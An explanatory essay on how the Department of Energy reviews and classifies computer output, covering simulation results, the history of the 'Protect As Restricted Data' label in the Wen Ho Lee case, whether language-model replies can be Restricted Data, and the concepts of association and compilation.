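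| Conference abstract | The public | Two DCs for the transfer to the unclassified network, then the Classification Officer or a delegate |

The raw data dump gives the position of every cell in the simulated bracket at every moment. No single number in it is a dimension of the bracket, but anyone who plotted the positions of the outermost cells could measure the bracket's shape. A DC can classify the whole file as Secret Restricted Data on that basis alone, without reading every number, which nobody could do. If the analyst wants to keep the dump for more than 180 days, the review may therefore take only a few minutes.

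One classified fact is enough to classify the file, though the DC would still need to know that nothing else in the dump was Top Secret. Declaring the file *unclassified* would be far harder, because the DC would have to rule out every classified fact. The DSS rules dealt with this problem by requiring reviewers to assume that any unintelligible data was classified at the level of the system it came from.

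The unlabeled plot shows one curve rising and falling, with no title, units or scale. By itself it probably reveals nothing about the bracket's dimensions, and the DCs may well pass it, but they should first ask what the curve represents and what the colleague already has. If an unclassified slide elsewhere shows the same curve with numbers on its axes, removing the numbers from this copy protects nothing. The DCs also need to check that the image file's name and any annotations in the file don't reveal what the plot omits.

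The decision covers only the plot they saw. If the colleague replies by email with a guess about which part it describes, the plot and the guess together may make a classified statement. Sinkula warns that a recipient's comments on an earlier message can create a classified association in this way. If the analyst later puts the plot in a new report on a classified subject, that report needs its own review.

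The labeled table lists the bracket's length and width beside the results. It is the easiest of the four to review because its headings closely match the guide topic. The DC marks it Secret Restricted Data.

If the analyst wanted an unclassified table, deleting the dimensions from the draft might be enough, provided that a reader could not work them out from the other columns. But the analyst could not put the bracket's name and its measurements in separate tables and argue that each table was unclassified. Los Alamos forbids this under what Sinkula calls the "Keystone Principle," which bars anyone from dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified.

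The one-paragraph conference abstract describes a faster way to calculate vibration. It contains no results from the bracket, and the analyst expects no trouble. But one sentence mentions that the work used a commercial program that has proved useful for designing weapons. The published list of paired topics shows that an unclassified program's usefulness for weapon design can itself be classified. The first DC to read the abstract points this out, and the analyst removes the sentence.

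Because the analyst wrote the abstract on the classified computer, that DC and a second one must then clear the file for transfer to the unclassified network. The Classification Officer reviews the abstract for release. It is by far the shortest of the four products, but more people have to read it than any of the others.

### What keeps the work manageable

The DCs in this example could decide quickly because they knew a good deal about the output before opening it. The analyst had chosen the bracket's shape and material, so a DC could look at the input file to see which classified facts might appear in the results. Even if the input file is unclassified, the program may add classified data of its own, for instance from a table of material properties, but a DC who knows the program can check for that too.

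The form of the output also stays the same from one run to the next, so a DC who has reviewed the table once knows where to look next time. The exemption for consistent output depends on this fixed form, which lets the Classification Officer approve fields without seeing the values that later runs will put in them. A comments field would be much harder to approve in advance, since an analyst could type anything there.

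A DC can also ask the analyst about the output. Nobody can apply a guide topic to an unlabeled curve without knowing what it measures. The analyst knows, and can explain in a minute or two why the curve has a kink, so Livermore's practice of starting each review with a conversation is sensible. The DC still has to check the answer against the file, because the analyst may have forgotten that a column contains something sensitive.

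Finally, a run may produce trillions of numbers, but the analyst takes away only a few plots, a table and some paragraphs of text. Livermore's restrictions on outward transfers help keep that amount small. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's early *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual* had already suspended the special categories for administrative files and Designated Unclassified Subject Areas, so users had to submit files to DC review or send nothing out.

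That manual lists the transfer computers' total disk capacity in August 2002 as 36 gigabytes. The tape service now has three terabytes, about eighty times as much, although the laboratory intends much of that space for large transfers *into* the classified network. Three terabytes of plain text would fill a billion pages at 3,000 characters a page. The DCs can keep up only because their colleagues ask them to review a tiny fraction of what the computers produce and leave the rest on the classified side.

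## What happened when there was too much output to review?

For decades, the weapons laboratories labeled computer output that was too bulky to review "Protect As Restricted Data" (PARD) and kept it inside guarded areas without deciding whether it was classified. Hoffman (2000), in *Lee Data Constraints Unclear*, traces this rule to the Atomic Energy Commission, which devised it in the early years of weapons computing. DOE ordered the laboratories to stop using PARD by June 30, 2002.

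### Boxes of paper

In the late 1950s, weapons scientists ran their calculations on mainframe computers and checked the results on paper. The punch cards, program listings and printouts could all contain weapons secrets. Bob Clark, a physicist who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos until 1995, told Hoffman that in the 1960s and 1970s a scientist might fill several boxes a week. When the boxes in the hallways became a fire hazard, scientists began putting them out once a week for guards to wheel to an incinerator.

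The laboratory could have avoided reviewing the printouts by treating them all as Secret, much as system-high marking does today. But Secret documents had to be kept in safes, and Clark said the whole weapons complex didn't have enough safes. PARD therefore dealt with a shortage of storage as well as of reviewers' time.

A 1995 Los Alamos security manual, quoted in *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* (Broad, 2000), defined PARD as a method of handling numerical and related output from classified computers. It applied when people could not readily tell whether the output was classified, given the "high volume of output and the low density of potentially classified data".

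Review was especially laborious because so few pages contained classified information. If only three pages of a 5,000-page printout gave the dimensions of a weapon part, a DC might have to read thousands of pages before finding one of them.

Scientists had to keep PARD on secure premises, but they could leave it on their desks overnight and didn't have to record its disposal. Broad contrasts this with the careful records that staff kept when they destroyed Secret and Confidential documents, but the difference was probably smaller by the 1990s than he implies. The Department of Energy's *Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (2000), a review by the department's inspectors, explains that DOE relaxed its accountability rules in 1991 and 1992. Without formal document tracking, sites could no longer determine whether someone had destroyed a particular document.

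According to Clark, scientists knew that PARD was not a classification and stamped anything "really secret" as Secret Restricted Data instead. So the physicist who ran the calculation quickly judged its contents, without a guide or a DC. Robert Henson, a former weapons designer at Los Alamos, told Broad that some of his PARD once blew out of an open laboratory window. Henson thought that the rule's two aims, high secrecy and relative openness, contradicted each other.

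### From printouts to files

DOE began issuing its own orders on classified computers in the 1980s. *Security Requirements for Classified Automatic Data Processing Systems*, which took effect in January 1980, replaced a manual chapter from DOE's immediate predecessor, the Energy Research and Development Administration. A 1985 version for headquarters staff, with the same title, defined classified information as Restricted Data, Formerly Restricted Data or National Security Information, and did not list PARD.

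A later order, 5637.1, did mention PARD. *Implementing Security Measures for Computer-Based Security Systems*, Faculjak's guide for designers at Sandia, quotes the order's policy that DOE would use all reasonable measures to protect computers handling "classified information or PARD". This wording distinguishes PARD from classified information, but the computers that held it needed the same kinds of protection, from guards and locks to secure communications.

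As disks and tapes replaced paper, Los Alamos extended the PARD label to electronic files. Ray Holmer, who had managed DOE's security program for classified computers, told Hoffman that the department had never intended this and that PARD was for printed copies. Order 5637.1 makes his claim harder to accept, since it covers computers that "process, store, transfer, or provide access to" PARD. That wording may have been meant to cover only data that would become PARD once printed. But a laboratory could easily have read it as permission to keep PARD on a disk.

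Los Alamos also gave files numerical security levels. Hoffman reports that a 1996 manual put unclassified data at level 3, PARD at level 5, Confidential Restricted Data at level 6 and Secret Restricted Data at level 9. The manual did not identify a level 4, so PARD came directly above unclassified data. Holmer said he had not known that the laboratory protected PARD on its computers less strictly than Restricted Data.

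### The Wen Ho Lee files

The difference between a PARD label and a classification mattered in the prosecution of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), Lee collected weapons files on the classified part of the laboratory's computer system, moved them to the unclassified part and copied them onto portable tapes between 1993 and 1997. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and a grand jury indicted him that December on 59 counts.

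The indictment described the files as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data, but they had no such markings when Lee copied them. Prosecutors had filed as evidence a 47-page laboratory analysis that, Broad reports, listed all the files as either PARD or unclassified. Cheryl Wampler, who wrote the analysis, testified briefly that PARD would have been "level five". Reviewers gave the files their higher classifications only in 1999, after the investigation had begun.

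Orr, in *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case*, cites court documents showing that the case involved at least 806 megabytes of data. The Senate Judiciary Committee gives more than 800 megabytes, "the equivalent of over 400,000 pages". Pincus (2001), in *Nuclear Arms Data Get New Classification*, also gives 400,000 pages.

These figures are consistent. The figure of 400,000 pages was calculated from the amount of data, at about 2,000 characters a page. At 3,000 characters a page, the same files would fill only about 270,000 pages. The number of tapes is a poor guide to the amount of data. Orr reports that there were 15 tapes and that investigators had found six. According to the Senate committee, each could hold 150 megabytes. Fifteen full tapes would therefore have held almost three times as much data as the court documents describe, so some must have been partly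 empty or held duplicates.

The sources also seem to disagree about whether Lee copied classified data or PARD. Orr and the Senate committee go by what reviewers later found in the files, while Broad and Hoffman report how the laboratory had labeled them at the time.

### What the label proved

Both sides agreed that the files contained nuclear secrets, according to Broad. They disagreed about what followed from the PARD label.

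The government argued that the label did not change what the files contained. One federal official told Broad that they included instructions for simulating a warhead, with exact dimensions that the laboratory would have guarded closely if they had stood alone. Holmer told Hoffman that everything from a classified computer counted as classified until a review showed otherwise. But he conceded, "Legally, we can't call it classified until it's undergone a classification review." Without a review, DOE could require people to protect the files but could not say what their classification was.

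Lee's lawyers pointed out that Los Alamos had given the files a low security ranking, but its officials were now telling judges that the same files were the "crown jewels" of American weapons research. They also argued that any important information was mixed in with a mass of harmless data that was almost impossible to decipher. Mark Holscher, the lead lawyer, complained that the government had not told the court or the public when reviewers assigned the Secret classifications.

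I think the government had the better argument about content, and the defense had the better argument about what the label showed about Lee's state of mind.

Because Restricted Data is "born secret", a warhead's dimensions keep that status even when a laboratory files them under PARD. But the 39 most serious counts also required proof that Lee intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. A jury could reasonably have asked how he was supposed to know the files were so sensitive when his employer had ranked them just above unclassified data.

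The argument about buried secrets is plausible for long tables of numerical results, but less so for input files, where anyone who understands the program can find the dimensions. Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos, testified that Lee had copied the codes, their databases and an input file, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The 1995 definition of PARD covered only output, so it excluded input files. One of Lee's lawyers nevertheless concluded from the evidence that the laboratory had protected every file, including the input files, as PARD. If he was right, Los Alamos had been using the label for material that a DC could have classified in minutes.

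No jury considered these arguments, because Lee pleaded guilty in September 2000 to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information. The judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail. Pincus attributes the collapse of the government's case partly to weapons scientists who reviewed the PARD material and found it less important than prosecutors had claimed. The Senate committee nevertheless considered the files extremely sensitive. This disagreement over the files' importance does not settle whether they were Restricted Data, because even information classified at the lowest level, Confidential, can be Restricted Data.

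### The cost of waiting

PARD let scientists use their results without waiting for a reviewer. A DC reading one page a minute for eight hours a day would need more than three years of working days to read the 400,000 pages in Lee's collection, which was a small part of what the laboratory's computers had produced. Requiring a full reading of every printout would have nearly stopped the work.

While PARD was on paper, its bulk also made it hard to steal. At 2,500 sheets to a box, 400,000 pages would fill 160 boxes, which a thief would have had to carry past the guards. The same data would fit on six of Lee's tapes. When the laboratory moved PARD from paper to files, it kept the lighter protection that had made sense for boxes of paper in a guarded building.

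Waiting also made the eventual review less convincing. By the time reviewers examined Lee's files, he was under investigation, and their findings could help send him to prison. The defense could therefore present an ordinary first review as an attempt to raise the classification after the fact. It could not have made that argument if a derivative classifier had marked the input files Secret Restricted Data in 1993.

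An earlier review might not have prevented the copying, though. According to Hoffman, prosecution exhibits suggested that Lee relabeled the PARD files as unclassified so that the network would let him transfer them. Someone willing to change a PARD label might also have changed a Secret one, unless the computer enforced stricter controls at level 9. The case is less convincing as evidence that PARD caused the security breach than as evidence that unreviewed files are hard to argue about afterwards.

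The 1995 definition would fit a language model's output on a classified network fairly well, except that it refers to numerical data. The model could produce a great deal of text, most of it harmless, with no easy way to tell which replies contained Restricted Data. But a physicist who labeled a printout PARD knew what had gone into the calculation, whereas a model's user may not know what went into a reply.

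### What replaced PARD

DOE was already planning to abolish PARD when investigators discovered Lee's files. In *Draft DOE M 471.2-2 (Classified Information Systems Security Manual)*, Landon (1997) asked the department's offices to comment on new rules that would end PARD on June 30, 2002. The final version, the Department of Energy's *Classified Information Systems Security Manual* (1999), kept that date. Hoffman reports that Los Alamos and Livermore had asked to keep PARD until then so that they had time to classify the old data and copy it to media such as compact disks.

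Until the deadline, the manual allowed the PARD marking only on printed output. The same information counted as Secret Restricted Data while it was inside the computer, so Los Alamos could no longer justify a lower security level for PARD files. Sites needed approval from headquarters to use the marking, and only people with a Q clearance and a need to know could see the printouts.

The table compares these interim rules with the rules for working papers that Sinkula describes at Los Alamos, which now cover most unreviewed printouts.

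| | PARD printout under the 1999 manual | Working paper at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the marking | A trained user | Often the computer, automatically |
| What the marking shows | No classification level | The highest level and category the contents might have |
| Minimum storage | A controlled area, locked outside working hours | The protection required for the level marked |
| When a review was due | Before the printout went to another site | Before staff finish it, file it permanently or keep it for more than 180 days |

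Like PARD, working papers let scientists put off a review, but the papers had to be fully protected and reviewed by a deadline. Stricter storage had also become easier because scientists printed less. A Los Alamos spokesman told Broad in 2000 that PARD was already fairly rare and that nobody had created new PARD in years.

The Department of Energy's 1999 manual already had rules on system-high marking and review for output in general, much like the later ones. It allowed sites to check markings on large volumes of output by sampling or with approved automated techniques, so DOE did not expect people to read everything even after PARD ended.

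The department also tightened its control of disks and tapes. In June 2000, after Los Alamos lost track of hard drives containing some of its most sensitive information, the Secretary of Energy ordered encryption for certain high-capacity media and a department-wide inventory. Sites also had to start formally tracking computer media that held compilations of weapons design and testing information. The department's inspectors noted that most existing rules had been written for paper, although a single disk could hold the equivalent of thousands of documents. Livermore formally tracked only about five thousand of its roughly one million classified documents.

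Tracking can show that a disk is missing and who last had it, but not which of its files contain Restricted Data. DOE and the Defense Department planned a further change for October 2001 that depended more directly on content. Pincus, citing a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, describes a new category called Sigma 16 for documents with design specifications that would let someone reproduce a working weapon. Each document would have a custodian, a list of people allowed to see it, and a record of every copy, transfer and destruction. Before staff could apply these controls to old PARD files, someone would have to review the files to find the specifications.

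## Which sentences written by a model would be Restricted Data?

A derivative classifier (DC) looks for information that is, in Sinkula's phrase, "in substance" the same as what a guide describes as classified. The test does not depend on who or what wrote the document, so a DC could apply it to a page from a language model today. But a model can produce sentences that an engineer seldom would, such as one that gives a precise but wrong production figure, and the rules do not mention these.

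Neither the Department of Energy (DOE) nor the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) appears to have published guidance on when a model's output is Restricted Data. DOE's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy on secure and responsible use, defines "output" as synthetic content, including text, code and images. ISOO's notice on AI systems concerns National Security Information and controlled unclassified information. A derivative classifier with a page of generated text would therefore have to rely on general definitions.

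The Department of Energy's regulations define classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information, and information as "facts, data, or knowledge".

Consider an invented example in which a topic in a classification guide makes the number of units of part B that Plant A produces each year Secret Restricted Data. The fact that Plant A makes part B is unclassified. The true number is 400. A laboratory has trained a model on the plant's reports, and someone asks the model about production. The table lists five possible replies.

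| Kind of sentence | Reply | What the rules imply |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passage | "Plant A completed 400 units of part B", word for word from a Secret report | Secret Restricted Data |
| Paraphrase | Plant A makes about eight units of part B a week | Secret Restricted Data, if the figure is close enough for the topic to apply |
| Conclusion | Plant A must make 400 units, judging by the rivets it buys | Secret Restricted Data |
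| False statement | Plant A makes 900 units a year | No clear answer |
| Refusal | The model will not discuss the figure the user suggested | Usually unclassified, unless the refusal reveals something |

### Repeated passages

A sentence copied from a Secret report reveals the same fact as the report. The DC can mark the sentence Secret Restricted Data based on the guide topic, without finding the report.

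The decision is harder if the sentence also appears in public. If DOE has officially released the figure, a DC can treat an identical statement as unclassified, even if the model learned it from a Secret report. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, so a model that repeats a leaked figure from a newspaper still produces RD. A senior DOE official will consider declassification if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

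Suppose instead that a journalist with no inside information guessed 400, and the model repeats the journalist's sentence. One could argue that the reply tells readers nothing they couldn't have found in the newspaper. But the newspaper's readers had no reason to trust the guess, and someone who knows that the laboratory trained the model on the plant's own reports may take the repetition as confirmation. DOE forbids people with access to RD to confirm such guesses, so the cautious view has more support in the rules. (The regulations' definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and agencies but does not mention software. The duty presumably falls on whoever releases the reply.)

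Published research on books suggests that the odds of a model repeating a report word for word vary enormously. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) calculated how likely more than a dozen models were to reproduce passages exactly. Even the largest models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on the same novel and recovered between 4 and 96 percent of it in nearly the original words, depending on the model and its settings.

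These results can't give a rate for weapons documents, because a famous novel is copied and quoted many times, whereas a plant's production report may exist in a single copy. They do show that a model can hold a long text almost in full, and that the model's owner can't assume it doesn't.

For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, including some on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. They estimated that a model can memorize at most about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly 450 megabytes for a model with a billion weights. When the training data exceeded that limit, the models memorized less and relied more on general patterns. A DC should therefore expect some replies to match a laboratory report exactly and others to convey its contents in new words.

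### Paraphrases

The words "in substance" cover replies like the second one. Eight units a week is 416 a year, so the reader learns the secret number to within 4 percent. The Department of Energy's definition of a source document also treats copying and rewording alike.

The rules give less help on how vague a paraphrase must be before it no longer conveys the same information. DOE draws such lines for some subjects. In its regulations, it presumes that the yield of a weapon (the energy of its explosion) is RD but that the yield *range* of an American nuclear test is unclassified, and it gives "less than 20 kilotons" as an example of a range. A guide could set a similar boundary for Plant A, for instance by declaring "hundreds of units" unclassified.

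If the guide has no such topic, two DCs could reasonably disagree about "several hundred". One would say that the phrase reveals the scale of production, which is mainly what a foreign planner wants to know. The other would say that the topic classifies a number, and that "several hundred" fits hundreds of different numbers. The second reading is closer to the topic's wording, but a DC who is unsure should ask the Classification Office.

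An engineer who wrote "several hundred" could tell the DC the exact figure and why they didn't give it. The model's user usually knows neither. Rewording can also make a statement more precise. A model might change "several hundred" in an unclassified report to "400" because it learned the exact figure elsewhere. A DC who checked only that the reply had an unclassified source could miss the change.

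### Conclusions the model drew itself

For the third reply, suppose that Plant A's unclassified purchasing records show that it buys 800 special rivets a year, and an unclassified drawing shows two of them in each unit. The model divides 800 by two to get 400 units a year. It could do this even if no document in its training data contained that figure.

The reply is still Secret Restricted Data. The guide topic covers the number of units, however someone obtained it, and a human analyst's answer from the same division would get the same marking. A conclusion that no guide covers would go to the Director of DOE's Office of Classification, like any other new information.

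According to Sinkula, an official can classify information as National Security Information (NSI) only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it. If a private company's model analyzed American war plans using newspaper reports, the analysis would not be NSI. The definition of Restricted Data has no such limit and covers "all data" on its subjects.

### The born-classified doctrine

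The Department of Energy (DOE) and its predecessors have consistently relied on the words "all data" to treat nuclear information as "born secret". DOE's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997) calls this the "born classified" concept and notes that the phrase does not appear in the Atomic Energy Act. The working group, chaired by James Wright of Sandia National Laboratories, recommended abolishing the concept.

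Wright's group thought the doctrine had been useful while the United States was trying to keep first its nuclear monopoly and then its lead over the Soviet Union. By 1997 DOE had declassified a great deal and issued classification guides for its programs, so the group believed that derivative classifiers almost never needed the doctrine. It also found the doctrine too rigid for commercial work, international cooperation and environmental cleanup. The group traced DOE's habit of "when in doubt, classify" to the doctrine.

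The group proposed three conditions for classifying nuclear information. The information would have to fall within the existing subjects, belong to the government or be under its control, and carry a risk of damage that an authorized official had identified. Under the second condition, nothing a private company's model derived from public sources could be RD. Under the third, even a weapons laboratory's model could produce a new and dangerous design idea that remained unclassified until an official identified the risk.

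The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1992), which the Meridian Corporation prepared from more than 200 interviews, recommended keeping the Restricted Data system with modifications. This was partly because the system was better designed than the one for National Security Information to protect scientific and technical information for a long time. But the study also acknowledged that classification could only delay the spread of nuclear weapons.

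DOE kept the presumption that new information is secret. The working group considered this doctrine nearly obsolete because the guides already covered DOE's work. Language models weaken that argument because they can combine subjects in ways that no guide's author considered. But they strengthen the group's objection that the doctrine is too broad. If every new sentence about weapons is presumed secret until one official has reviewed it, a model can create presumed secrets faster than anyone can review them.

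### Privately generated Restricted Data

The same question arises outside the laboratories, where a company with no government contract might develop a model from public data and find that the model had written something within the definition of RD. Under Department of Energy (DOE) regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing. DOE must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but need not reveal any details.

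This power has rarely been used, as far as the public record shows. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, described the classification of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, as the only case. It published a correction after the director of DOE's Office of Classification, Andrew Weston-Dawkes, recalled at least one other, which involved a different laser method of separating isotopes.

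The procedure is somewhat inconsistent with the born-classified doctrine. If private information is RD as soon as it exists, the Secretary only confirms its status by signing. DOE's presumption that new information is classified supports this reading. But the regulations also state that DOE "may classify" private information, which suggests that it isn't RD until the Secretary acts. A company could possess RD without anyone knowing it under the first reading, but could lawfully treat the text as its own until notified under the second.

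The second reading is fairer to the company, which has no access to the guides. The first offers more protection, since a dangerous text could spread widely before the Secretary heard of it. The choice matters little to a weapons laboratory, because text its model produces for government work is government information from the start.

### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979, the government asked a federal court to stop the *Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. The government argued that the article contained RD. Morland had never held a security clearance and said he had put the article together from public sources and interviews.

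According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government argued that some concepts in the magazine's article were not public, and that it could restrict even public information if someone had drawn it together in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Both arguments apply closely to language models. Warren accepted that the article contained important concepts he could not find in the public realm, and he issued a preliminary injunction against its publication.

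The magazine appealed, but before the court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing similar information from another private researcher, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case and the *Progressive* printed the article. No higher court has decided whether the Act can stop private citizens from publishing what they have worked out themselves.

In a report to the 96th Congress, the House Committee on Government Operations examined Restricted Data alongside secrecy orders on inventions and controls on cryptography. The committee appended Richard Hewlett's history of the born-classified concept.

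*AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies the case to today's models. It argues that instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be RD even if a model synthesized them from public sources, and that there is "a high chance" of liability for communicating them. It also suggests that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena developers in order to evaluate a model's outputs.

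The first claim, that such text could be RD, follows from the definition. The prediction about liability goes further than the case supports. Warren's order was preliminary, and he was deciding whether to stop an article whose author understood what he was publishing. The Act's criminal provisions on communicating RD require intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or at least reason to believe the communication would do so. A developer whose model unexpectedly produced a dangerous paragraph might have neither that intent nor reason to believe it would have that effect.

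### Can a model work out what nobody told it?

Experiments suggest that a laboratory can only partly keep a fact out of models' replies by leaving certain documents out of the training data, because models can do more than repeat their training text.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed city that no training example identified. The models could still often identify it as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. The results were less reliable with small models or complicated hidden patterns.

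Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) found a limit to this ability in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, then asked questions that required both. The models failed to combine two invented facts when they had to answer immediately. They succeeded when one of the facts came from their original training or when they could reason in writing first. The models included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than those of 2026, so newer models may not fail in this way.

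Leaving documents out of the training data can still help. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology. These models had learned much less about the subject than models trained on the unfiltered data, with little loss of ability elsewhere. But they could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering the training data would not protect a system that retrieves documents on the subject.

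None of these experiments involved weapons data. For Plant A, they suggest that removing every report containing the number 400 would make the model less likely to state that number, but the model might still be able to work it out from the purchasing records and the drawing.

The kind of fact matters too. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) distinguishes facts of nature, which any skilled investigator might discover, from "subjective" information, which reflects human decisions. A shipping date is subjective, and an adversary cannot calculate it from physics. If a model gives the correct date of a secret shipment, the date, or traces of it, was probably in its data. A model that gives a correct property of a metal may have derived it, as a foreign physicist could.

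The best argument against classifying a model's scientific conclusions is that if a commercial model can reach a result from textbooks, other countries can too. The Director must consider whether knowledgeable observers could readily see the result. The argument for classifying them is that reaching a conclusion takes work, and a correct answer in one sentence saves a weapons program the time it would have spent on the problem and on wrong answers it might have pursued. If a guide topic covers the result, the DC must apply the topic and need not resolve this question.

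### False statements

The fourth reply, that Plant A makes 900 units a year, conveys no classified fact. The guide classifies the number of units the plant actually makes, which is not 900. A foreign planner who believed the reply would be misled.

A DC should not clear the sentence just because it is wrong. If the DC marks correct figures Secret and passes incorrect ones as unclassified, anyone who knows about this practice can tell from the decision whether a figure is true. If readers had thought ten figures were equally likely, clearing one rules it out and leaves nine. When a question has only two possible answers, clearing the false one reveals the true one. For example, clearing a sentence because it falsely states that Plant A does *not* use a certain process would reveal that it does.

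Sinkula describes a related rule for assessments of foreign nuclear programs, under which a technical evaluation that uses American RD to confirm or discredit foreign information is itself RD. An expert's finding that a foreign claim is nonsense depends on secret knowledge and may reveal some of it. Calling a statement "unclassified because incorrect" is the same kind of evaluation, though this rule does not extend to a model's mistakes about an American plant.

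DOE's regulations do not settle whether a false statement can be RD. The word "facts" in the definition of information suggests that it cannot. The word "data" is less clear, since people commonly speak of incorrect data. The requirement that disclosure could cause "undue risk" also counts against classifying a harmless error.

The best argument for classifying the sentence anyway is that the DC can do so without knowing the true figure. A specific figure for Plant A's production falls within the subject of the guide topic, and marking all such figures alike does not reveal which are correct. A DC who is qualified to review production reports also may not remember this year's total.

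The best objection is that this practice would have no obvious limit. A novelist's invented number would be Secret, as would every wrong guess by a student. People would also come to distrust the marking, since a document marked "Secret" might not contain a secret. DOE counts overclassification as an error, and a DC could hardly defend the marking by citing a fact that the document does not contain.

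On a classified network, the laboratory can protect the reply as a working paper. Marking it Secret Restricted Data does little harm there, because the people who see the marking are also allowed to see the correct figure if they need it for their work. If someone wants to send the reply to an unclassified network, the DC should ask them to delete the figure instead of deciding whether it is harmless. The remaining text can then be cleared on its own merits, and nobody outside learns whether 900 was right.

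Many false statements are partly true. A reply may give the wrong number of units but correctly describe how the plant makes them. If the true number is 400, a planner would learn nearly as much from "410 units". A DC can treat a nearly correct statement like a paraphrase, although the decision would again depend on how close it is to the truth.

### Refusals

A refusal usually contains no technical information. If a model declines every question about production at Plant A, its refusals show only that its developers consider the subject sensitive, which is often public knowledge.

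A refusal can reveal more when it depends on the answer. If an official dismisses wrong guesses about a number but falls silent at the right one, a listener can infer the number from the silence. A model that screened its replies for correct classified facts could reveal them in the same way. The definition of classified matter covers this case in principle, because it includes anything that "reveals" classified information.

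When someone requests a document whose existence is classified, the Department of Energy (DOE) may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists. This protects the secret only if DOE gives the same answer whether or not the document exists. A model's refusals would need the same consistency. The model should decline because of the subject of the question, before any part of the system checks whether a figure supplied by the user is correct.

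There is a persuasive argument that a DC should not classify a single, general refusal. DOE requires cleared employees to decline to answer too, and they could not do so safely if declining were itself a disclosure. The argument is weaker when a model explains its refusal. "I can't discuss production figures" is harmless, but "I can't discuss that figure because it appears in a Secret report" confirms the user's guess and identifies a source.

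The rules don't address refusals that are harmless individually but revealing when compared with other replies. A derivative classifier reviews the document at hand, and the reply that makes a refusal revealing may be in another user's conversation.

### How this differs from simulation output

A Classification Officer can sometimes approve simulation output in advance because its form never changes, but a language model's reply doesn't report a fixed set of quantities. For example, a question about parking at the plant could produce a paragraph about traffic, or one that mentions how many truckloads of part B leave each week.

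The simulation's analyst can also explain the results, whereas a model's user can explain only the question. The missing explanation matters little when the DC wants to mark a reply as classified, since the fact is classified whether the model reproduced it from training data, reworded it or derived it. It matters more when the DC wants to clear a reply, because the DC has to consider whether a vague phrase refers to a precise classified fact, or whether an unfamiliar figure is a classified number from a program the DC has never worked on.

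Finally, a simulation with the same program and inputs will normally give the same or nearly the same results, but the laboratory's employee could ask the model the same question about Plant A five times and receive all five replies in the table. If the first reply was the refusal and a DC found it unclassified, the employee could not rely on that decision for the second reply.

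## Can a text be classified when every statement in it is public?

A text can be classified even if every statement in it is available in a library. One reason is that official information does not automatically become unclassified when it appears in public. The Department of Energy's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process* repeats this rule for people who write about their work for the department's intelligence office.

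The harder cases involve statements that are each unclassified. UCOR, one of the department's contractors, tells its staff that even unclassified information needs a review if it falls within a classified subject area. A derivative classifier (DC) may therefore have to decide whether a page of individually unclassified facts is classified as a whole.

### Association and compilation

Sinkula defines an association as two or more different unclassified facts that make a classified statement when combined in a specific way. Suppose that Plant A sends all its part B to Building 12 at another site, and that the only tenant of Building 12 is the Harbor Project. Both facts are unclassified, but a guide topic classifies the Harbor Project's use of part B as Secret Restricted Data, and anyone who reads the two facts together learns of that use. Classified facts can also form an association, which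 then has a higher classification level or a more restrictive category than the separate facts.

According to training slides from the Department of Energy (2014), information about civilian nuclear reactors is unclassified, but the same information is classified in the context of naval nuclear propulsion.

A compilation is a large number of often similar items whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classifying the whole. Suppose 200 firms supply Plant A and each mentions this on its own website. A list of all 200, arranged by the part each makes, would show an adversary which parts the plant gets from a single small firm. None of the websites discloses that, and the list would also save the adversary months of collecting names.

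The two concepts differ in who may apply them. The Department of Energy's order on identifying classified information requires associations to be based on existing guide topics. A derivative classifier can classify the sentences about Building 12 because a topic already covers what they reveal. Without that topic, the classifier would have to refer the question to a higher authority, as with any other gap in the guidance.

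A derivative classifier can also classify a compilation if a guide topic covers it. If none does, the Director of the Office of Classification decides for Restricted Data, under the federal regulations on document review (eCFR, *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*). For Formerly Restricted Data, an appropriate Defense Department official may decide instead. For National Security Information, the order requires an original classifier to decide.

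Markings also differ between associations and compilations. In a portion-marked document, each portion that contributes to an association gets the association's level and category. A document classified as a compilation never has portion markings, and it must include a notice that nobody may use it as a source for classifying other documents. No single entry is secret, so without the notice, a later author who copied one supplier's name from the list might mark an ordinary purchase order Secret.

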